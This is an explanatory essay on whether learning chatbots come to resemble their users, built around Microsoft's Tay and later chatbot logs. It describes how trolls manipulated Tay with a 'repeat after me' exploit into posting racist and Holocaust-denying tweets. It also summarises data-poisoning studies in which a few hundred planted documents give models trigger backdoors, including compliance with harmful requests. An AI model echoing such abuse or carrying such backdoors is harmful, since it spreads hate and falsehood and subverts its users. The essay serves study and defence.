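# Do chatbots that learn from their users come to resemble them? The dilution argument and the evidence

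## The claim that Tay would have come to resemble its users

Some chatbots keep learning after their release because their developers use people's messages, or their ratings of the replies, to update the program. People began arguing publicly about whether such chatbots come to resemble their users, and which users, in March 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and misogynistic abuse.

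Trolls, meaning users who deliberately feed a system abusive or misleading input, influenced Tay early. The journalist Jack Crosbie thought that Microsoft had stopped Tay too soon and that the trolls' influence would have faded with more time. This is an instance of the dilution argument, which holds that hostile early input loses its influence as ordinary input accumulates. The argument rests on several assumptions about people and software, and the Tay episode is a poor test of all of them.

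### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research and Bing teams gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. According to the bot's website, as quoted by Snopes, Tay was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24 and would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users could reach it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft had some reason for confidence because XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, already had about 40 million users. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology Microsoft posted two days after the launch, also describes filtering, stress tests and user studies with diverse groups.

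Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m. on 23 March, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking the mainstream. The thread drew 315 replies. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the post as a call to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

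For some hours the trolls had mixed results. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author went through the 4chan threads but had no access to Tay's code, found people trolling more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how the bot worked. At about 16:50, one user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were up on /pol/. The blog gives no time zone. If its times are Pacific, its time for the first /pol/ thread agrees with Know Your Meme's. The instructions would then have appeared at about eight in the evening in New York, and the trolls would have had this trick for only the last four or so of Tay's sixteen hours.

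Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute, when it signed off just past midnight. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that it had gained over 50,000 followers by then. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, thought that Microsoft had mistaken a spontaneous joke for a "coordinated" effort, since people will type outrageous things at a chatbot without being organised. The difference matters for any forecast of what would have happened next. An organised campaign ends when its organisers tire of it, but if thousands of people each find it funny to corrupt a bot, newcomers can replace the ones who get bored.

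Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on once, on 30 March, while working on the program. The bot told users "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before the company shut it off again. Because it was stuck in a loop, its tweets are no evidence of whether a week away from the trolls, or any repair, had changed it.

### What Tay copied and what it produced unprompted

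Users dictated much of the abuse that Tay posted. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to coax an antisemitic remark out of Tay, got a reply that deflected the subject, and then used "repeat after me". Users exploited a picture game in a similar way. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and write a message over it, and users sent it photographs of Hitler. Based on a search through the tweets, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributed many of the nastiest to this kind of copying. None of these cases is evidence of learning, because a program that learned nothing could produce them all.

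Tay wrote other tweets without any such command. During an ordinary chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about pop music, it replied with a tweet about rape. Tay's tweets also didn't consistently take one side. Within 15 hours, it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also tweeted "i love feminism now".

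BuzzFeed News, IEEE Spectrum and Walker all concluded that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was reusing it on other people. That is possible, but an unprompted insult has at least two other explanations. One is that it came from the material Microsoft used before the launch. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, argued that the bot was toxic before any member of the public had talked to it, and BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users* mentions a closed test in which a tester asked Tay if it would kill baby Hitler and it replied "of course". Exploring Possibility Space similarly read the Gervais line as a sentence that the software had assembled from a large body of text, with the wrong man's name in it.

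The other explanation is that Tay was briefly echoing what users had just told it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) describes a troll suggesting to Tay that Jews were probably behind the 9/11 attacks, and Tay stating the claim as fact soon afterwards. A bot that builds its replies from recent messages would do this even if it retained nothing from them a week later.

The blog's author first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system and came out again in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding the text only directly after the command, although he did not rule out that persistent trolling can corrupt a bot. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*, saying that Tay had not learned racism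 at all and had most likely reflected things that people told it, probably more than once. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* left the question open, which seems right.

If Tay was mostly repeating abuse that users dictated, it had learned little abuse for later users to dilute, and removing one function would have fixed most of the problem. If the abuse came from the text that Microsoft had collected before launch, it would have remained after the trolls left. Crosbie's forecast concerns the third possibility, that Tay had learned abuse from its users and could learn something else from other users.

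Microsoft could have settled the matter by explaining how Tay learned, but its apology neither described this nor named the vulnerability. The company never said whether a message changed the program for everyone or only the replies to its sender. The website's promise of an experience "more personalized for you" suggests some adaptation to individuals, while CNN described one central program that picked up language from everybody. Microsoft also did not say how soon a message could influence later replies, or how much weight one message carried against the text in the bot before launch. CNN observed that the filtering of the original data did not seem to extend to what Tay picked up afterwards, but this too was an outsider's inference. Three years later, New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) still criticized the company for identifying its training material only as "public data".

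Microsoft's staff also shaped what Tay said. The bot had prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold. Know Your Meme reports that Microsoft altered the bot's learning during the day, and Quartz reports that it blocked users who had provoked offensive tweets. Even a complete archive of the 96,000 tweets would therefore reflect both users' influence and Microsoft's.

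### How a chatbot can learn from its users

Nobody outside Microsoft knows which method Tay used, and the main possible methods respond quite differently to a change of audience.

The crudest way for a chatbot to learn from its users is to store their phrases. The program saves pieces of what people type, then replies with one or more that seem to fit a new message. Ftrain described Tay this way, again as an outside observer. A stored phrase remains until somebody deletes it. As the store grows, the program will pick any one phrase less often, but a question that matches an old insult closely enough can still make the program repeat it a year later.

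When a bot learns by imitation, developers train it to say what its users say. Training adjusts the numbers in the bot's statistical model of language so that sentences like the users' become more probable. A single message usually has only a small effect, which later training can strengthen, weaken or erase, depending on how the developers set up the process.

Learning from ratings, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, trains a bot to produce what its users approve of. The bot need not end up talking like them, since courteous people may reward rude jokes and people who swear constantly may prefer clean, factual answers. At most, it comes to reflect the tastes of the users who rate its responses.

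Finally, context, the text that a model reads when it answers, shapes the reply without changing the model. Whatever a troll types may dominate the next few lines and then drop out when the conversation ends, leaving nothing for later users to dilute. "Repeat after me" may have been an extreme case, with the whole reply copied from the message before it.

Many systems combine several of these. Crosbie evidently had storing or imitation in mind. He described a "call-and-response circuit" through which users got Tay to say certain words, which Tay then absorbed into its other responses. As the previous section showed, it is disputed whether Tay absorbed them.

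### Crosbie's prediction and Leith's objection

In *What If Microsoft Let Tay, Its Weird A.I. Chatbot, Live a Little*, published in the online magazine Inverse, Crosbie complained that the shutdown had cut off an experiment. He did not defend what Tay had posted, and he found it understandable that a large company would not want its name on it. But he thought a bot that parrots the collective input of thousands of people, in a relatively unmoderated setting, might have turned into something worth studying. Trolls had taught Tay first, but a teachable bot could later learn from other users.

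Crosbie supported this with a comparison to forums of the early 2000s such as Something Awful, Bodybuilding.com and 4chan. These forums let people talk without most of the usual constraints, and racism and sexism quickly became normal there. Even so, Crosbie wrote, some form of community and consensus developed. His example was /lgbt/, a thriving board on 4chan, even though gay and transgender users meet slurs on many of the site's other boards. In his account, hateful voices stand out in such places but are never the only ones there.

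He thought Twitter was similar, in that the loudest users are often just the ones most eager to wreck something new. He compared the first day to a time-limited online poll, which a determined group can easily swamp. Given more time, he thought, Tay's responses would "most likely" have moved back toward "a more centrist, representative sample of the people interacting with her". He doubted that as many trolls would still have been coming a week or a month later.

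The comparison with 4chan gives a reason to expect that hostile users will not drive everyone else out of an open forum. It is weaker evidence that Tay would have been moderate, because 4chan's different groups have separate boards, and a reader who dislikes /pol/ can stay on /lgbt/. Tay, by contrast, had one public account and, if CNN's description is right, one shared program behind it.

A month later, the writer Sam Leith disagreed in the magazine Prospect. In *Leith on life*, Leith (2016) denied that Tay's output was representative of human interaction, or even of Twitter. Tay responded to the users who chose to interact with it, and he argued that a naive robot teenager is an irresistible target for a certain kind of person. He called it a "troll magnet" and compared the urge to target it to the urge to teach somebody else's parrot to swear.

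His objection is about selection bias, which more data does not correct. A pollster who interviews only people leaving a football ground learns about football fans, whether the sample is a hundred or a million. By the same reasoning, Tay could have stayed online for a year and still have received messages mainly from the kind of people who want to talk to it.

Leith also guessed that the trolls wanted only attention and that no real political anger lay behind their abuse. If so, Tay's output would be a fair guide to what those users considered most taboo. He offered no data for this guess, and it could support either side of the argument. People who want attention may leave once the headlines stop, as Crosbie expected, or they may stay as long as the bot keeps giving them something shocking to screenshot. Like Crosbie, Leith wanted Microsoft to put Tay back online.

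### Three meanings of "representative"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "representative", which can refer to at least three different things.

A bot may be representative of the messages it receives, with each message counting equally. A person who sends a hundred messages then has a hundred times the influence of a person who sends one. A simple learner produces this message-weighted average unless someone designs it to do otherwise.

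A bot may instead be representative of its interlocutors, the people who talk to it. This average is person-weighted, meaning that each person counts once, however much they type. It can differ greatly from the message-weighted average. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a bot, of whom 50 are trolls who send 100 messages each and the other 950 send two each. The trolls are a loud minority, making up 5% of the people but sending 5,000 of the 6,900 messages, or about 72%. The bot would sound mostly like the trolls if it were message-weighted, but not if it were person-weighted.

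In the widest sense, a representative chatbot would resemble the public at large. To achieve this, a developer would have to correct for who chooses to talk to it, and person-weighting can't do that because it doesn't account for people who never do. Tay was intended for young Americans on social media and messaging services, but its actual users were whichever of them, and whoever else, chose to talk to it that week.

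Crosbie's phrase "the people interacting with her" best fits the person-weighted meaning. On that reading, Leith's objection doesn't refute his claim, because Crosbie didn't say that Tay would resemble Twitter users as a whole. But he also wrote "centrist", which needs separate evidence that the people talking to Tay were moderate as a group. Leith doubted that they were.

Another problem with "centrist" is that a representative sample of a population includes its extremes. If 5% of what a bot hears is abusive, and it reproduces what it hears in proportion, then 5% of its output will be abusive too. At Tay's rate of 96,000 tweets in a day, that is 4,800 abusive tweets. Tay could therefore have become "representative", as Crosbie forecast, and still have been a bot that no company would keep online. To be moderate in every reply, a bot has to do something other than sample, such as favouring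 the most common kind of answer or filtering out the worst.

### The four premises of the dilution argument

For Crosbie's forecast to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Trolls lose interest.
2. Ordinary users supply most of the later input.
3. The learner gives that later input enough weight to change the bot's replies.
4. The bot's behaviour does not change who comes to talk to it.

The most natural of these is that trolls lose interest, and Crosbie's reason for it, that novelty attracts them, is sensible. But a claim about what happens after a week or a month needs observations from after the first day, and Tay ran for only sixteen hours. Hostile use may well have been rising when those hours ended, since the instructions for "repeat after me" had been posted only that evening. A launch day with heavy press coverage is also too unusual to be a good basis for projections.

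Even if the trolls did drift away, ordinary users might leave just as fast, since Tay was a novelty to them too. If both groups shrink by nine-tenths, the bot receives a tenth as many messages in the same proportions, so the trolls' boredom alone does not show that ordinary users would come to send a larger share of the messages. Checking this for Tay would require knowing how many people wrote to the bot, how many messages each of them sent and how many of those were hostile. Microsoft published none of this. Outsiders could count Tay's public tweets and its followers, but a follower may never have written to it, and the conversations on Kik and GroupMe were not public.

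Tay's sixteen hours online can't tell us how much weight it gave to later input, because it remains unclear whether it retained anything from its users. The closest thing to the experiment Crosbie wanted is an anecdote. Exploring Possibility Space quotes an anonymous developer on the forum Hacker News who said his chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He traced this through the logs to one particularly vitriolic person. He left the bot running to see if it would recover, and some months later he found it much less racist, though it still occasionally produced something racist.

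This is one unverified comment, with no counts and no description of the software, and the bot ran in a small online community that may have been nothing like Twitter. Still, the comment fits Crosbie's expectation that later talk dilutes early abuse, and it suggests that the dilution can be slow and incomplete even when the abuse came from a single person.

The premise that the bot's behaviour does not change who talks to it is the easiest to overlook, and Tay's first day offers a hint against Crosbie on this point. BuzzFeed News describes Tay's decline as snowballing, as others noticed that people could get the bot to say almost anything and joined in. Trolls also shared screenshots of their successes, which advertised the bot to like-minded people. This looks like a feedback loop, in which a bot's output changes the input it later learns from. If an abusive bot attracts trolls and puts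 off everyone else, early hostility can sustain itself, and too little ordinary input arrives to dilute it.

This is only a hint, though, since we can't tell from a few hours whether people came because of how Tay was behaving, because an easy trick was going around, or because Tay was in the news. The loop could also work in reverse if a bot stopped giving shocking answers and the trolls got bored and left.

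Crosbie acknowledged that, as a white man, he belonged to the group that Tay's output had hurt least, and he proposed finding some way to shelter users who did not want to take part in the results. The proposal is decent, but the users most likely to take shelter from an abusive bot are the ordinary users whose messages his forecast depends on.

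## Who talks to chatbots, and how much of the talk is hostile

Microsoft never published Tay's conversations, so testing whether trolls lose interest and ordinary users then supply most of the input requires data from other chatbots. Researchers have released several large logs of real chatbot use since 2016. Hostile or toxic messages are a minority in all of them, but it is much less clear whether their share falls over time.

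### Fifteen weeks of BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website on 5 August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to it if they agreed that Meta might release their conversations, and a checkbox let them withhold individual conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the 227,637 conversations shared by 17 November. Meta also used these conversations to train a successor.

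A safety classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, flagged messages during these conversations. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial, and they contained 29% of the human messages. Ordinary users therefore supplied most of the input, as the dilution argument requires. The adversarial conversations were only slightly longer, with about 12 human messages each against 10 in the standard ones, so there is little sign here of a loud minority like those on social platforms. But these figures are for conversations, not people, and a single troll can start many conversations.

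Xu and colleagues admit that the 5% cut-off is "relatively arbitrary". In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flagged message is enough to cross it, so the adversarial group includes people who said one rude thing in a short chat. A lower cut-off changes the picture considerably:

| Flagged messages needed to count as adversarial | Share of conversations | Share of human messages | Human messages in these conversations that people judged inappropriate |
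|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 29% | 23.0% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 54% | 17.9% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 65% | 16.2% |

At the 1% cut-off, adversarial conversations contain most of the human messages, partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include something the classifier will flag. Still, the share of input from "ordinary users" depends heavily on how much rudeness the definition of an ordinary user allows.

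Judging single messages avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues paid online crowdworkers to rate about 13,000 messages, with three workers voting on each. The workers judged 10.3% of the human messages inappropriate, against 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's. A bot that repeated its users' messages at random would therefore have sent inappropriate messages about nine times as often as BlenderBot 3 did. But Meta's software kept BlenderBot 3's rate down by replacing any reply that the safety classifier flagged with a stock change of subject.

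Removing the trolls would not have closed the gap. Even in standard conversations, the crowdworkers judged 4.8% of human messages inappropriate, about eight times the bot's rate there. Roughly a third of all inappropriate human messages came from these standard conversations, and more than three-quarters of what people typed in adversarial conversations was not inappropriate. The messages of trolls and ordinary users therefore overlap a good deal, although the dilution argument treats the two as separate groups.

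### Toxic text and hostility toward the bot

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured toxicity in conversations with newer and more capable models. For *WildChat*, they offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who let them publish the transcripts. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, they collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. They then checked the text with two automatic classifiers. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, and the open-source program Detoxify flagged 8.12%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. The researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier on its own misses many toxic messages.

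But "toxic" is a broader category than "hostile". Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so only about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged for something else, such as violence or harassment. Someone who asks for an erotic story has little in common with the 4chan users who targeted Tay, though a bot that learns by imitation will still take in both kinds of text. The sexual requests may persist longer, since pranksters get bored, while someone who wants explicit text has a reason to return for as long as the bot supplies it. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one ready-made prompt for getting round ChatGPT's restrictions, from just 211 addresses, an average of 18 uses each.

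Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tried to separate toxic text from hostility toward the bot. They used 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare language models. They searched the user messages for phrases aimed at the assistant, such as insults, threats and attempts to override its rules. This search and OpenAI's tool mostly picked out different messages. Among 223 messages that OpenAI's tool had marked as harassment or hate but the search had missed, only 8% attacked the assistant. Most of the rest asked it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke.

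Together, the two methods flagged about 5% of user messages. After correcting a narrower version of this count for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. That may be too low, because one of the researchers reread 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four that should have counted. The sample is tiny, but if a similar proportion held across the whole log, the real rate would be many times higher.

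A third large log, *ShareChat* (2025), has lower toxicity rates than WildChat. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that people had made public through share links on five services between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages and Detoxify 4.1%. The share flagged by OpenAI's tool ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, which people use mainly for search, to 4.0% on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

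The choice of classifier can reverse such comparisons. Claude's users had the highest rate of the five services with Detoxify (5.6%) and the second lowest with OpenAI's tool (2.7%). The sample included only 946 Claude conversations, and Yan and colleagues collected data from the services over different periods. Differences of one or two percentage points are therefore weak evidence that one service attracts more abusive people than another.

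The ninefold gap between BlenderBot 3 and its users does not appear in these two logs. In WildChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 5.18% of the bot's replies and 6.05% of the users' messages. In ShareChat, it flagged slightly more of the replies (3.2%) than of the user messages. This is probably because a bot that grants a request for explicit text has to write that text itself. The gap was large for BlenderBot 3 because human judges were rating a heavily filtered bot that mostly made small talk.

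### How people end up in a log

Everyone in these logs either agreed to publication or chose it, which affects the rates in ways that are hard to correct for. WildChat's visitors had to accept the terms before typing. This probably put off people with private business, and Yan and colleagues suspect that people behave better when they know they are being recorded. But the service was free and required no account, which would suit people who didn't want their name attached to a request. ShareChat's contributors published their conversations afterwards, and people tend to share exchanges they consider presentable or useful. BlenderBot 3's users could withhold conversations that embarrassed them.

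The effect can be large. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool on ShareGPT, an earlier collection of shared conversations, it flagged 0.16% of user messages. The rate in WildChat was almost forty times higher. Publishers also remove toxic conversations. The full version of a later WildChat release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, has 4,743,336 conversations, while the cleaned version, *WildChat-4.8M*, has 3,199,860. Someone who studied only the cleaned version would miss about a third of the conversations, including nearly all the hostile ones.

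Bots on the same website also attract different users. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user harassed the bot ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The rates differed most in users' opening messages, sent before the bot could have provoked them, and much less in later messages. Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of the variation comes from which users a model attracts, although their data can't separate this from people tailoring their prompts to a particular model.

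This supports Leith's objection about who chose to talk to Tay. A thirteenfold difference between models on one website means that no single rate of hostility applies to all chatbots. Tay may well have been near the top of the range. It replied in public, where trolls could show off the results, whereas people in the newer logs typed privately to models that would not repeat their words to strangers.

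### Do people talk to bots as they talk to people?

Crosbie's comparison with online forums assumes that people treat a bot roughly as they treat each other. *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) tested this with the popular chatbot Cleverbot and found that people swore more at the bot than in messages to other people.

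Older studies of abuse are hard to compare because they count different things. Tysome (2006), in *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence*, reported that Antonella De Angeli of Manchester University had found that 11% of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky were pornographic. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) cites De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) for an 11% level of "abuse", which may be the same finding under a broader name. According to *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023), De Angeli and Jabberwacky's creator, Rollo Carpenter, also found that 10% of the words people typed to the bot related to insulting or offensive language. That would be far more abuse than if 10% of conversations contained some. The 2019 paper's own search for abusive keywords in 600,000 customer conversations found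 abuse in about 5% of the material.

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) had eight gender studies students label messages that people had sent to three bots. For two of the bots, the researchers chose messages from conversations with many swear words and slurs, so the high rates of abuse labels (27% and 21%) do not describe normal use. The students labelled every message sent to the third bot, CarbonBot, which tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to offset the carbon from their flights. Of those labels, 6.7% were for abuse, which included mild rudeness.

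Across the three bots, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the bot itself. In a Twitter dataset that Cercas Curry and colleagues used for comparison, only 47% was aimed at the other person in the conversation. About 40% of the abuse of bots was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist and 12% insulted the bot's intelligence. Racism and attacks on other groups were rare. Zeng and colleagues found far less abuse aimed at the bot among messages that a classifier had marked as harassment. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams chose their samples, but people also have more reason to ask for toxic text from a model that can write it well.

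If Tay's later users had resembled the people in ConvAbuse, they would more often have taught it to proposition people or call them stupid than to deny the Holocaust. This partly supports Crosbie, because ordinary users would have supplied little of the political extremism that made Tay notorious and might have diluted it. But the sexual abuse would probably have persisted. Tay's persona was female, and of the three bots in ConvAbuse, the one with a woman's name and voice received significantly more sexual harassment and sexism than the others.

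### Does the hostility fade after launch?

Zhao and colleagues plotted WildChat's toxicity month by month. In April and May 2023 the bot's replies were toxic more often than the users' messages. After June the bot's rate dropped sharply below the users' and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an update that OpenAI made to its models on 27 June. They do not claim that users became less toxic, and the bot's improvement is not evidence that they did. The audience was also changing, since the GPT-4 half of the service shut down from July to October for lack of money, and ChatGPT was already several months old when the log began.

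Users' habits change over time, but the changes differ between services. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot with those in WildChat. Copilot users' conversations grew longer and their messages more complex, each by a factor of about 1.5, while WildChat's conversations and sentences became slightly shorter. These are changes in how people worked with the bots, and they don't show whether users were abusive.

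The closest thing to a comparison of users before and after a chatbot's launch comes from BlenderBot 3. Before the release, Meta brought in a small number of users through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these users had far fewer adversarial conversations and set off the safety classifier less often than users after the launch. After the launch and its press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. This fits Crosbie's view that publicity attracts trolls, and gives some reason to expect fewer of them once the publicity ends. But Xu and colleagues give no figures for the advertising test, and they report the fifteen weeks after launch as a single total. No published log seems to give the weekly rate of hostile messages to one chatbot from its first day.

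Hostility can rise during a conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that in conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53% of users' second messages to 1.25% of their twelfth. Their phrase search produces many false alarms for this kind of language, so the exact rates are doubtful. The rise looks like growing frustration. Attempts to override the model's rules, by contrast, were most common in the opening message, as one would expect from people who arrived with a plan. A bot that annoys its users could therefore keep receiving abuse even without any trolls.

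Novelty is also a poor explanation for some of the abuse in the older logs. ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist, dates from 1966, and people were still abusing a version of it between 2002 and 2007. CarbonBot's 6.7% comes from fourteen months of conversations about carbon offsets.

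## How fast later input outweighs early input

Even if the trolls drift away and ordinary users send most of the later messages, the bot changes only if it gives those messages enough weight, which is the third premise of the dilution argument. If a learner averages its input, we can calculate how much it will change with simple arithmetic. Neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current chatbots, can respond more strongly to a few examples than an average would, whether those examples are good or bad. They can drop a bad habit after about a hundred good examples or pick one up from 250 bad documents in a vast body of clean text.

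For now, assume that the bot's replies have no effect on who writes to it or what they write.

### Averaging with and without forgetting

Imagine a chatbot that receives 100,000 messages in a chaotic opening period, 60% of them hostile. After that it receives 50,000 messages a day, 5% of them hostile. If it gives every message equal weight, the hostile share of its material after *d* days is

(60,000 + 2,500*d*) / (100,000 + 50,000*d*).

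This comes to 42% after one day, 14% after ten and 8% after thirty. The formula can also be written as 5% plus 110/(*d* + 2) percentage points, where the second term is what remains of the bad start. That term shrinks quickly at first, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before (two days, then four, then eight), and it never reaches zero.

A bot that replaced half of its old material with new messages every day would have a hostile share of 5% plus 55 × (1/2)^*d* points after *d* days, or 5.4% after a week. If the trolls then came back for one day and 60% of that day's messages were hostile, the share would jump to about 33%, because that day's messages would make up half of the bot's memory.

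The weight a bot gives to recent input determines both how fast it recovers from a raid and how far the next raid moves it. If the newest day makes up a fraction *w* of the bot's memory, the remains of old abuse shrink by that fraction every day. A day of raiding closes the same fraction of the gap between the hostile share of the bot's memory and the hostile share of the raid's messages. A developer therefore can't speed up recovery by changing *w* alone without also making the bot absorb new abuse faster.

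| Learner | Hostile share after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After a raid on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all messages equally | 41.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Replaces a tenth of its memory daily | 54.5% | 31.3% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Replaces half of its memory daily | 32.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 32.5% |

Without further raids, all three bots end up at 5%, the hostile share of later messages rather than of later users. More time therefore removes the influence of unusual early input, but not the influence of a minority who keep sending many messages. If later input resembled what people typed to BlenderBot 3, the bots would end up at about 10%. Even at 5%, Tay would have posted thousands of hostile tweets a day.

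### How neural networks forget

Each batch of training text slightly shifts a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that make up the network. The network doesn't keep a list of messages to average, so an old message affects it only through those shifts, which later batches can undo without anyone intending it.

How much recent messages outweigh early ones depends largely on how the developers train the model. If they shuffle the complete log and retrain the model from scratch, early and late messages count about equally. If they keep training yesterday's model on today's messages, recent messages tend to count for more. They can also replay old data alongside the new so that the model keeps its earlier skills. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, even when the replayed text is generated by the model itself,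 although most of the experiments used tiny models of up to 46 million parameters. A developer who replayed an old chat log would also train the model again on any abuse in it.

Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from research on privacy. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured how well an attacker could recover information about particular training examples. Attacks on standard image, speech and language models worked less well on examples the model had not seen recently. But Jagielski and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, a model can remember an example forever. A mathematical proof shows that early examples fade, but it covers a simpler kind of training with added random noise and doesn't apply to language models, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

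Forgetting seems to be fast at first and then slow. In *FOREVER* (2026), a model with 600 million parameters learned a series of tasks, and it forgot earlier tasks about seven times faster in the early stages of new training than in later ones. All of the imaginary bots also forget fastest at the start, so we can't tell from this result which of them a network resembles.

Studies differ on how completely models forget early material. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), researchers added one extra batch of text to a model's training and then continued training without it. The model's recall of the batch fell and then levelled off, and larger models forgot less. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found more complete forgetting in models that had seen a test's questions during training, which raises their scores. With enough further training, the benefit became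 insignificant even for questions that a model had seen 12 times.

The difference may come from the data the models were trained on afterwards. In the 2024 experiments, forgetting was also incomplete when the later training included no new data, and the 2022 model was trained on the same dataset dozens of times. A chatbot that receives new conversations every day should come closer to forgetting its early input completely, unless its users keep typing the same few things.

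Networks also forget some kinds of material faster than others. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, reports that models that move on to new data quickly forget noisy examples, such as mislabelled ones, slowly forget unusual examples, and never forget typical ones. An insult that ordinary users also type now and then would probably count as typical.

Forgotten material can also come back. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some email addresses a model had apparently forgotten became extractable again after it trained on text that shared short sequences with them. People who quote a chatbot's old offensive remarks back to it might revive them in a similar way.

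These studies mostly test whether a model remembers a particular text. But a bot could forget every sentence the trolls typed and still have learned from them that insulting people is a normal way to reply. Experiments in which researchers deliberately teach a model bad behaviour provide better evidence about learned habits like this.

### When the number of bad examples matters more than their share

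In data poisoning, someone adds documents to a model's training data to teach it an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as is normal practice. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training text, meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

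Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of planted examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough to make a different backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the formulas that best fit the fine-tuning results, the number of planted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

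This probably doesn't refute the dilution argument, although in the equal-weight learner a hundred times as much clean input cuts the influence of the bad input to roughly a hundredth. The likely explanation for the difference is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it. All the examples that do contain it support the same response.

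If that is right, ordinary messages dilute abuse mainly where ordinary users and trolls talk about the same things. Suppose that 100 of a bot's 50,000 daily messages mention the Holocaust and that trolls write 80 of them. Hostile messages may make up only 5% of the total, but they make up 80% of those on that subject, and more chat about music would not change that. Several of Tay's most notorious replies were on subjects of this kind. Ordinary messages can more easily dilute a general habit of rudeness, because nearly every polite conversation is evidence against it.

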